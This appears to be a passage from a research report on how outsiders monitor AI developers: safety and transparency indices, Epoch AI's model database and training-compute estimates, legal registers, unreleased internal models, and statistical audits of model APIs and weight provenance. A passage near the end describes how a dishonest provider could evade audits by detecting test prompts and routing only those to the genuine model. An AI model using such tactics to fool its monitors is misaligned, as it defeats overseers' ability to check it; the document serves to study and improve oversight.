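All nine letter grades are consistent with rounding down, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ (2.3) although a B- is 2.7. Rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B- and reduce the number of companies with an F from three to one, Mistral. The numerical scores are therefore a better basis for comparison.

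Comparisons over time are easier here than in the Stanford index, because the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added only two, on safety incidents and military use, and kept largely the same panel, with one new member. Of the eight companies graded both times, Meta rose, four fell and three kept the same letter. Both new indicators belong to the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the total. If they had lowered a company's grade in that domain by a full point, its overall score would have dropped by only 0.17. That could still move a company across a letter boundary, so a one-step fall such as OpenAI's is weak evidence of worse conduct. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is stronger evidence.

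The Future of Life Institute reports in the text of its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades barely reflect this. Anthropic still has the best grade for safety frameworks and its overall grade is unchanged, while Meta's overall grade went up. The reviewers aren't necessarily wrong, because a framework can become more detailed about risks while becoming less firm about stopping, and one grade covers both. But the grade is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular promise is still in place.

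### What each design rewards

The Stanford index is easier to check because anyone can read a question, the company's answer and the reason for the score, and then dispute that point. The institute publishes the evidence it gave to the reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential. A reader can't tell whether the seven reviewers nearly agreed on a C or split between a B and a D, or how much weight each gave to a particular fact.

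Expert judgement has an advantage when a company's conduct contradicts its documents, because a points system built around disclosure doesn't measure conduct. On whistleblowing, the Stanford team gives a point to a company that discloses a protection policy. The institute's reviewers also considered what happened to employees who spoke up. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

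The reviewers still have limited evidence about how companies behave. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It has no indicator for how well companies protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare them. Some of the evidence against companies comes from undecided lawsuits over deaths and self-harm, so reviewers had to choose how seriously to take the allegations.

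The two indices rank companies in a similar order. Anthropic leads the eight companies that appear in both, and Mistral and xAI are near the bottom of each. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth of the eight for transparency but seventh for safety. It had published technical details about its model but no safety framework. The similarity may mean that transparent companies also behave more responsibly. It may also mean that both indices partly measure disclosure, since reviewers can only give credit for what they can see.

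Unanswered surveys make this problem worse. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit there and misses the chance to fill gaps elsewhere. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Answering the survey could easily account for that difference.

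Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found too little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal deployment, and it indicated that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. A monitor would want to know this, but the institute listed it as a weakness. A rival that did the same thing without disclosing it would have avoided that criticism.

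Asked about its last place, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral is known for open models, which users can download and modify. Its objection is partly reasonable for indicators such as protecting safeguards against later modification, because a developer loses most of its control once the weights are public. But Mistral also has no published safety framework or whistleblower policy, and open developers can write both. Some of its models also have closed weights, including Medium 3, the flagship that the Stanford team scored in 2025. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

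The Future of Life Institute also takes part in the policy debate, which is another reason for caution. Its home page invites visitors to "take action" and lists the index alongside advocacy projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Two of the information-sharing indicators reflect policy positions. One covers companies' engagement with AI safety regulation, and the other covers whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would account for a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That is too little to move Mistral out of last place, but more than the 0.05 points that separated xAI from a D-.

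The outside panel and the published evidence limit the institute's influence over the result, although the institute chose the panel and some panellists are campaigners too. The Stanford team discloses its own interests. For example, one member co-founded an AI company, and another joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised that year's scores.

### Do grades change what companies do?

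The best evidence that these indices lead companies to disclose more comes from 2024. In their reports to the Stanford team that year, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 added something, and several disclosed their training compute for the first time. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for roughly half of their points. The index very likely prompted these disclosures, since they first appeared in documents written for it.

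But this was mostly a change in what companies disclosed, and some disclosures were easy to make. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. The new reports don't show that any company tested a model more thoroughly or delayed a release because of its score.

The study of the White House commitments found that eleven of sixteen companies published nothing adequate about how they protected model weights. A year later, in the 2025 edition of the Stanford index, eight of thirteen companies earned the point on preventing model theft. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different sets of companies, and the index has one question on the topic where the earlier study had three. Still, Anthropic and Google both earned the point despite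 having cited security as a reason for withholding other information, which supports the earlier study's argument that companies can safely disclose this much about how they protect model weights.

Of the companies that the Stanford team contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues record several of the excuses without naming the companies that gave them. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on business customers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which undermines the third excuse.

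Those three companies may also show when grading works. Business customers take on some of the risk of the models they build into their products, so they have reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and a score of 95 supports that claim. IBM clearly prepared for the test, since almost all its answers follow the format of the team's sample answers.

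The five leading developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum and took part in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, publicity puts the least pressure on the companies whose models matter most for the pledges.

Asking companies the same questions repeatedly at least leads them to openly decline to answer some of them instead of staying silent. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose the answer to 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons, for example that publishing training compute could help competitors work out its methods. These answers earn no points, but outsiders can learn from them that the company considered the question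 and chose not to answer.

An effect from the AI Safety Index is harder to find. Meta's grade improved after it published a more detailed safety framework, which is what a successful index might produce. But the Future of Life Institute itself links the recent round of framework updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, and its reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude had shifted after a change of leadership. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition, skipped it for this one and fell to an F. A company that dislikes its grade can stop cooperating, and the institute can do little except grade the company on less evidence.

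The Future of Life Institute gave each company specific recommendations, which will make it easier for a later edition to check whether the companies responded. For example, it asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins. As of 2 December 2026, the institute's home page still listed only the Summer 2026 edition.

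## Public databases of AI models

The Stanford index and the AI Safety Index both start from a list of companies, but anyone monitoring AI releases also needs a list of models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI development, keeps what it describes as the largest public database of AI models. It goes back to 1950, and anyone can download it for free.

The database helps a monitor establish that a model exists and judge roughly whether it is large enough for a pledge or a law to apply, but it does not grade developers. Judging a model's size this way depends on its training compute, which developers of the most capable models now rarely publish.

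### How a model gets into the database

New models reach the database through a weekly automated Google search and staff who follow company announcements, news coverage, benchmark results and academic papers. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for an entry. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, some part of the model must learn from data, and someone must have trained it. Almost any released model meets these conditions, but a model that a company keeps secret fails the first, however powerful it is.

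Staff then mark some entries as notable. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised task, historical significance or a high training cost. The cost has to exceed $1 million in 2023 dollars or reach 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the 1% rule applies, so the threshold rises with the industry's spending. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

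A separate flag marks frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. But the guide to the database's fields and an Epoch AI analysis of how long training runs last both use the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that staff clarified the criterion in May 2025, yet both versions were still online in 2026. The citation threshold is also inconsistent, since one page still gives it as 1,000. Anyone who quotes a count of "frontier" or "notable" models from this source should say which definition they used.

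Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but others can take months. The documentation mentions accuracy audits, but the notes attached to 1,690 of the entries are more useful to outsiders because they give the evidence or calculation behind a figure. A reader who disagrees with an estimate can redo it and submit a correction.

### How complete the entries are

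On 27 November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, up from 3,545 on 13 June, an average increase of about eight a week. Some of the additions were older models that staff added late. Of the total, 1,128 were notable and 138 had the frontier flag. The table gives Epoch AI's own count of entries with a value in the fields that matter most for monitoring.

| Field | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
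| Publication date | 3,718 | almost 100% |
| Organisation | 3,656 | 98% |
| Whether and how the public can use the model | 2,881 | 77% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Share of the chips' peak speed achieved | 63 | 2% |

The database is therefore close to complete on who made a model and when, and patchy on how they trained it.

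Confidence labels show how precise the estimates are. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines them as 90% intervals, with "Confident" meaning within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Even a Confident estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a 90% interval of 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, so it couldn't settle whether a model was above 10²⁶, the threshold in New York's law on frontier models.

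The labels are also easy to misread. Each one describes the least certain of three figures (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. For example, a 2026 table from Epoch AI gives no training compute for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but labels it "Confident". The same table labels GPT-4 "Likely", although the documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate.

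### Two ways to estimate training compute

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published enough to do the calculation twice.

The first method counts operations. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

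training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, also from parameters and data.

The second method starts from the hardware. By Meta's count the model took about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for such training. Chips never sustain their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, so the calculation needs a utilisation rate. At 40%, with 3,600 seconds in an hour:

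(30.8 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is about 16% higher. The two would match at an average utilisation of about 35%, well within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. The most likely explanation is that the 40% applies to chips that are running well, while the chip-hour total also includes time lost to faults and restarts. Chip-hours may also cover later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens leave out. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when both methods are possible, because it avoids guessing the utilisation.

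The hardware estimate is sometimes the lower of the two. For the older Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from hardware, again assuming 40% utilization, and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from parameters and tokens, so the 40% assumption was slightly too low. Both gaps are much smaller than the threefold margin that the Confident label allows, so outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes the inputs.

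Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model is a common mistake, and it affects a compute estimate much more than the choice of method does. These models, which include many recent ones, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, and its listed training compute is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 235 billion into the formula would give about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

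### When the developer publishes neither input

When a model's token count and chip-hours are both unknown, one way to estimate its training compute is from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

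Its researchers tested the method on models whose compute they already knew. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2.

Benchmark scores can give a respectable outside estimate of a model's training compute, but the method has become less reliable. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates the compute of newer ones. Reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer a question, weaken the relationship further, and Epoch AI doesn't use the method on them. A compute estimate derived from benchmark scores also can't serve as separate evidence of how capable a model is, because it only restates those scores.

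Another fallback is to estimate training compute from developers' remarks. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that remark to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The listed figure, 3.4 × 10²⁵, is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic could have used three times as much compute without contradicting its remark, even though the listed figure looks as precise as the one for Llama 3.1 405B.

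These methods produced a list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025. Researchers added 22 more that they thought were probably below this threshold but couldn't rule out. The number of announced models above the threshold at that point was therefore probably between 33 and 55.

The Epoch AI table, which runs to May 2026, doesn't give even a rough training compute figure for that year's closed frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Some open-weight models lack figures too. The table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January, but nothing for its successor, Kimi K2.6, or for Z.ai's GLM-5. Weights show how many parameters a model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on. Some older estimates are also missing from the table, such as the speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the earlier list gave for Claude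 Opus 4.

A partial disclosure can leave a model's training compute uncertain, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, the cluster would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It would pass 10²⁶ in 12 days, reach 2.6 × 10²⁶ in a month and 8.6 × 10²⁶ in a hundred days. Astra's total is therefore very probably above 10²⁶, but outsiders can't say by how much without knowing how long the run lasted.

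Press reports can make such estimates less accurate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has the right unit in its headline, but its text gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, each of which holds 72 chips.

### What the blanks do to the frontier flag

A top ten by training compute can only include models that have a compute figure. Adding Epoch AI's published estimates for Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) to the 33 models in the mid-2025 list gives a top ten that ends with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. On those figures, a 2026 model with a published 4 × 10²⁵ would count as frontier even if a dozen closed models without published figures had used ten times as much. The closed models would not count unless staff flagged them by judgement, which the published definition doesn't mention.

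The flag in effect gives developers a reason not to disclose, because a model whose inputs are published can be listed among the largest in the world while a bigger model with no disclosures is left off. The records for the largest models also go out of date. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. The summary may have needed updating, since its count of models was also out of date. But "largest known" will increasingly mean "largest that someone could estimate". Grok 4's own figure is rated Speculative, so its formal range runs from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸.

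Training compute would be an imperfect guide to capability even if the databases listed it for every model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 gets 150 and Grok 4 gets 147, with overlapping margins of error, although the estimate for Grok 4's training compute is more than seven times higher. Epoch AI also argued that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the run for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4.5. The July 2023 White House commitments, which OpenAI joined, limit their model-specific promises to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. A monitor who judged this by training compute would have placed GPT-5 outside those promises, because GPT-4.5 was already out.

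The capability index avoids some of these difficulties because anyone with access to a model can test it. The index is the better tool for deciding whether a model released in 2026 belongs to the frontier, but it can't rank a model that outsiders can't use.

### Hugging Face and commercial model lists

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers stronger evidence about open-weight models because it holds the files themselves. Each model has its own repository, which runs on Git, a version-control system that records every change with a date and a unique identifier. Outsiders can see when the developer uploaded the weights, whether they added the model card the same day and which sentences of the card changed later. Outsiders can also download the weights and count the parameters.

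Suppose a company promises to publish safety results at launch. Epoch AI's database would give the launch date and a link. The repository's history could show that the company added the safety section to the model card three weeks later. A company's own website rarely shows this kind of late addition.

The record isn't tamper-proof. A developer can fill a repository in private and open it later, so the upload date may be earlier than the release. The owner can also delete the repository or rewrite its history, so a careful monitor saves a copy on the first day. Other users upload copies and altered versions, so the number of repositories is a poor measure of the number of models. Epoch AI searches the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face for any that its staff have missed.

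The main limitation is that companies don't upload their closed models. The commercial site Artificial Analysis keeps a more current record of the closed models on sale. Its page on GPT-6 Astra lists test scores, the suppliers that offer access and the model's knowledge cutoff, and notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter count. It also gives Astra five scores on the site's index, from 43 to 57, one for each effort level a user can select. A database that treats Astra as one model with a single level of capability hides that difference, which is larger than many gaps between rival companies' products.

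### Registers that the law requires

All of these lists depend on what developers choose to reveal, whereas a legal register can require them to disclose information. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, and large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the thresholds as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million.

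Under New York's RAISE Act, a company has to work out its own training compute, so gaps in public databases don't affect whether the law covers it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. An outside estimate that covers only the main training run could therefore put a model below the legal threshold when its total compute is above it. A company also counts as a frontier developer if it has started training a model above the threshold or intends to use that much compute, so the duty can begin before any release.

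But New York registers developers, not models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and the register will contain far fewer names. It will also change slowly, since companies must file a disclosure statement at least every other year, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. Outsiders may learn more from the law's other requirements, which include reports about individual models, than from the register.

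China's filing system is closer to a list of products. Companies must file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services it has accepted. These lists give outsiders an official record of what Chinese companies may offer and who is responsible for it. Because the requirement covers only services offered to the public, companies don't have to file models they use only in-house.

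### Models that appear late or not at all

Models that companies use only internally are the largest gap in the public lists. The lists can include such a model if its developer has talked about it publicly. Epoch AI listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it, and the 2026 table has an entry for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician with the status "Unreleased". The lists can't include a model that nobody has announced, and data-centre records can't identify it.

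In 2026, OpenAI revealed that it was using unreleased models when it publicized its work on mathematics. In February, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an "internal model" on ten research problems. In May it announced a mathematical result from an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 1 August Willison (2026) quoted the company's statement that ten more results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Astra's release began on 3 September, so OpenAI was using some version of it on hard research problems at least a month before any customer could. Outsiders know this because the company wanted to show off the results, and a company that used an internal model for something less flattering would not have that reason to disclose it.

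The largest of these disclosures came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and didn't disclose the model's name. The manuscripts arguably meet Epoch AI's requirement for reliable documentation that a model exists. Entering the model in the database would still be awkward, because each entry needs a unique name and outsiders can't tell whether this model is related to the earlier ones.

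OpenAI published estimates of the compute its unreleased model used to solve math problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. These estimates cover only the compute used to run the model, so they can't fill a database's field for training compute.

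The papers have a much better public record than the model that wrote them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, and that the repository preserves the history of those changes. Anyone can look up which version of a proof was online on a given day, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the model, which was still unreleased at the end of October, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026).

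Staged releases cause a different problem because a single date can't describe them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without opening it to the public. A monitor would want to know when training ended, when staff began to use the model, when the first outsiders got access and when the public did. The database's publication date can be the date of publication, announcement or release. For OpenAI's o3, the Epoch AI table gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version that testers used. Whether OpenAI published its safety documents "before release" could depend on which date a monitor picks.

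Some dates are also placeholders. If Epoch AI's staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. Monitors who compare such a date with the date on a system card might find a two-week delay that never happened. They should check the original announcement before accusing a company of publishing late.

Updates under an unchanged name are the hardest to spot. Developers often give each version a dated identifier, which lets a database keep versions apart. The Epoch AI table lists the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, and the later one scores about four points lower, though the margins of error overlap. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives the default version as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. If OpenAI changed the model without notice, the name wouldn't reveal it, though the missing date doesn't mean the company does this.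 The database entry would also stay the same and would still link to a system card for an earlier version. To detect the change, an outsider would have to test the model repeatedly and compare the answers.

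## Measurements taken from outside: testing released models and observing data centres

Outsiders can test a released model repeatedly without the developer's help. They can also compare published weights for signs of shared ancestry and use satellite images to estimate how much computing power a company has.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in many ways, and two different answers don't show that they came from different models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses this by comparing many answers from an online service with many from a copy of the model known to be genuine, and testing whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

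Their main test used 25 prompts, each a 100-character piece of Wikipedia that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They drew about ten continuations per prompt from each source. To compare two continuations of the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token, or the same character if the service returned only text. They then calculated:

difference = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

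Suppose two answers from the reference copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the service also match in 12, and one from each match in only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, but identical models should give a figure near zero. To see how often chance alone produces a figure this high, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference. The false-alarm rate, the share of faithful services that the test wrongly flags, is therefore also 5%.

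At the 5% significance level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

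Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services from nine providers that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, and 11 of the 31 services failed. If all 31 had matched the reference, a 1% rate would have produced about 0.3 false alarms, so chance can't explain the result. Testing a service on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and published their code, so others can rerun the audit.

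The test doesn't reveal what a failing provider did. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. But Perplexity may still have been running Llama, because its answers looked less varied than the reference answers, and a changed setting could also cause that.

### Why closed models are harder

Some of the auditing methods that *KBF* (2026) compares need a local copy of an open model, while others use the developer's own service as the standard. Only the second kind works for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI has. An outsider can use it to check whether a reseller's answers match the developer's, or whether the developer's answers match last month's. But if OpenAI had tested one version for its system card and launched another, even a sample from launch day would come from the second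 version, and later comparisons against it would not reveal the switch.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They then tested eight models at each of three services by fingerprinting, which means asking set questions and finding the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

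To measure the error rates, the researchers built six services, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues had a similar false-alarm rate of 4.67% but missed 18.67% of substitutions.

With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false mismatch on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. But four of them matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so careless routing or a fingerprinting error seems more likely than fraud in those cases.

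A resold model can also match its fingerprint and still behave differently from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's own service to about 37% through the resellers. In one test of attempts to get round its safeguards, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67. A watchdog that tested Gemini through a reseller would have reported it as safer than it was. Anyone checking a safety pledge should buy access from the developer and record when and how they did so.

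### Watching a service for changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a service for changes at a cost of about 14 cents a year. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to each of 189 services and requested a single token, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities carry much more information than the token itself. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes.

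Frequent testing makes false alarms a bigger problem. The researchers accumulated 42.8 service-years of hourly checks, or about 375,000 comparisons, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of spurious changes. To avoid this, they counted a shift only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. This makes the 37 changes they detected fairly credible, but it also means they missed smaller ones.

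Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of tracking, which is mildly reassuring. But at least one of them was a dated version, which a customer would expect to stay fixed, so the result may not hold for an undated name like Astra's. The researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

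Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts its output towards one of them. Daily monitoring of 53 services for 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which requests for an old Mistral model were redirected to an entirely different model. The services were cheap, averaging $1.20 per million output tokens, so it's unclear how well the method would work on expensive frontier models. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning.

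Even a real change may not involve a new model. Chauvin and colleagues point to infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the software and hardware running a model leave recognisable traces in its text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that rounding errors can also make honest runs of the same model on the same task differ. And a detectable difference may have little practical effect. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports little association between its audit results and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A detected change is a good reason to rerun safety tests, but it's weak evidence that the model has become more dangerous.

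*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider might evade testing by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by mixing answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect. Ordinary product decisions can also interfere with testing. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

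Similar methods can identify a model that a developer has put online anonymously before its launch, which would help establish when outsiders first had access. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested one such model, which later turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, and got consistent measurements before and after its identity was revealed. With short prompts alone, three unrelated services would also have passed as matches, but adding longer prompts ruled them out.

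### Testing whether one model descends from another

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check whether it is related to other models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, do this by using the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and which unit performs which function depends on chance. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, adjusts the units but leaves them in the same positions.

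The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the two models were trained separately, the pairs come out in random order, so unit 1 might pair with unit 3,072. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. A standard formula then gives the probability that unrelated models would line up so well by chance.

The researchers tried this on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. The test detected all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The tester can set the false-alarm rate exactly. At 1%, the test would wrongly flag one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs by chance, but the related pairs gave such extreme results that a much stricter threshold would still detect them.

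The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Without such a test, people who maintain a database have to rely on the developer's claim about a model's parent or leave the field blank. Knowing the parent also helps them estimate training compute, because the total for a fine-tuned model should include the original training run. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in the parent, monitors know which other models to check.

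Anyone can hide a model's ancestry from the exact version of this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns the units first. It separated related from unrelated pairs in their experiments, but it can't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Neither test shows which model came first, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent also count as related, so a monitor still needs the upload dates. Both tests also treat a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as unrelated to it, so a company could copy much of a rival's behaviour this way without either test detecting it.

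If a model's weights are closed, testers can examine only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they produced the same first token. They declared a relationship only if the suspected descendant agreed with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships they declared were real, and they found 80–90% of all real relationships.

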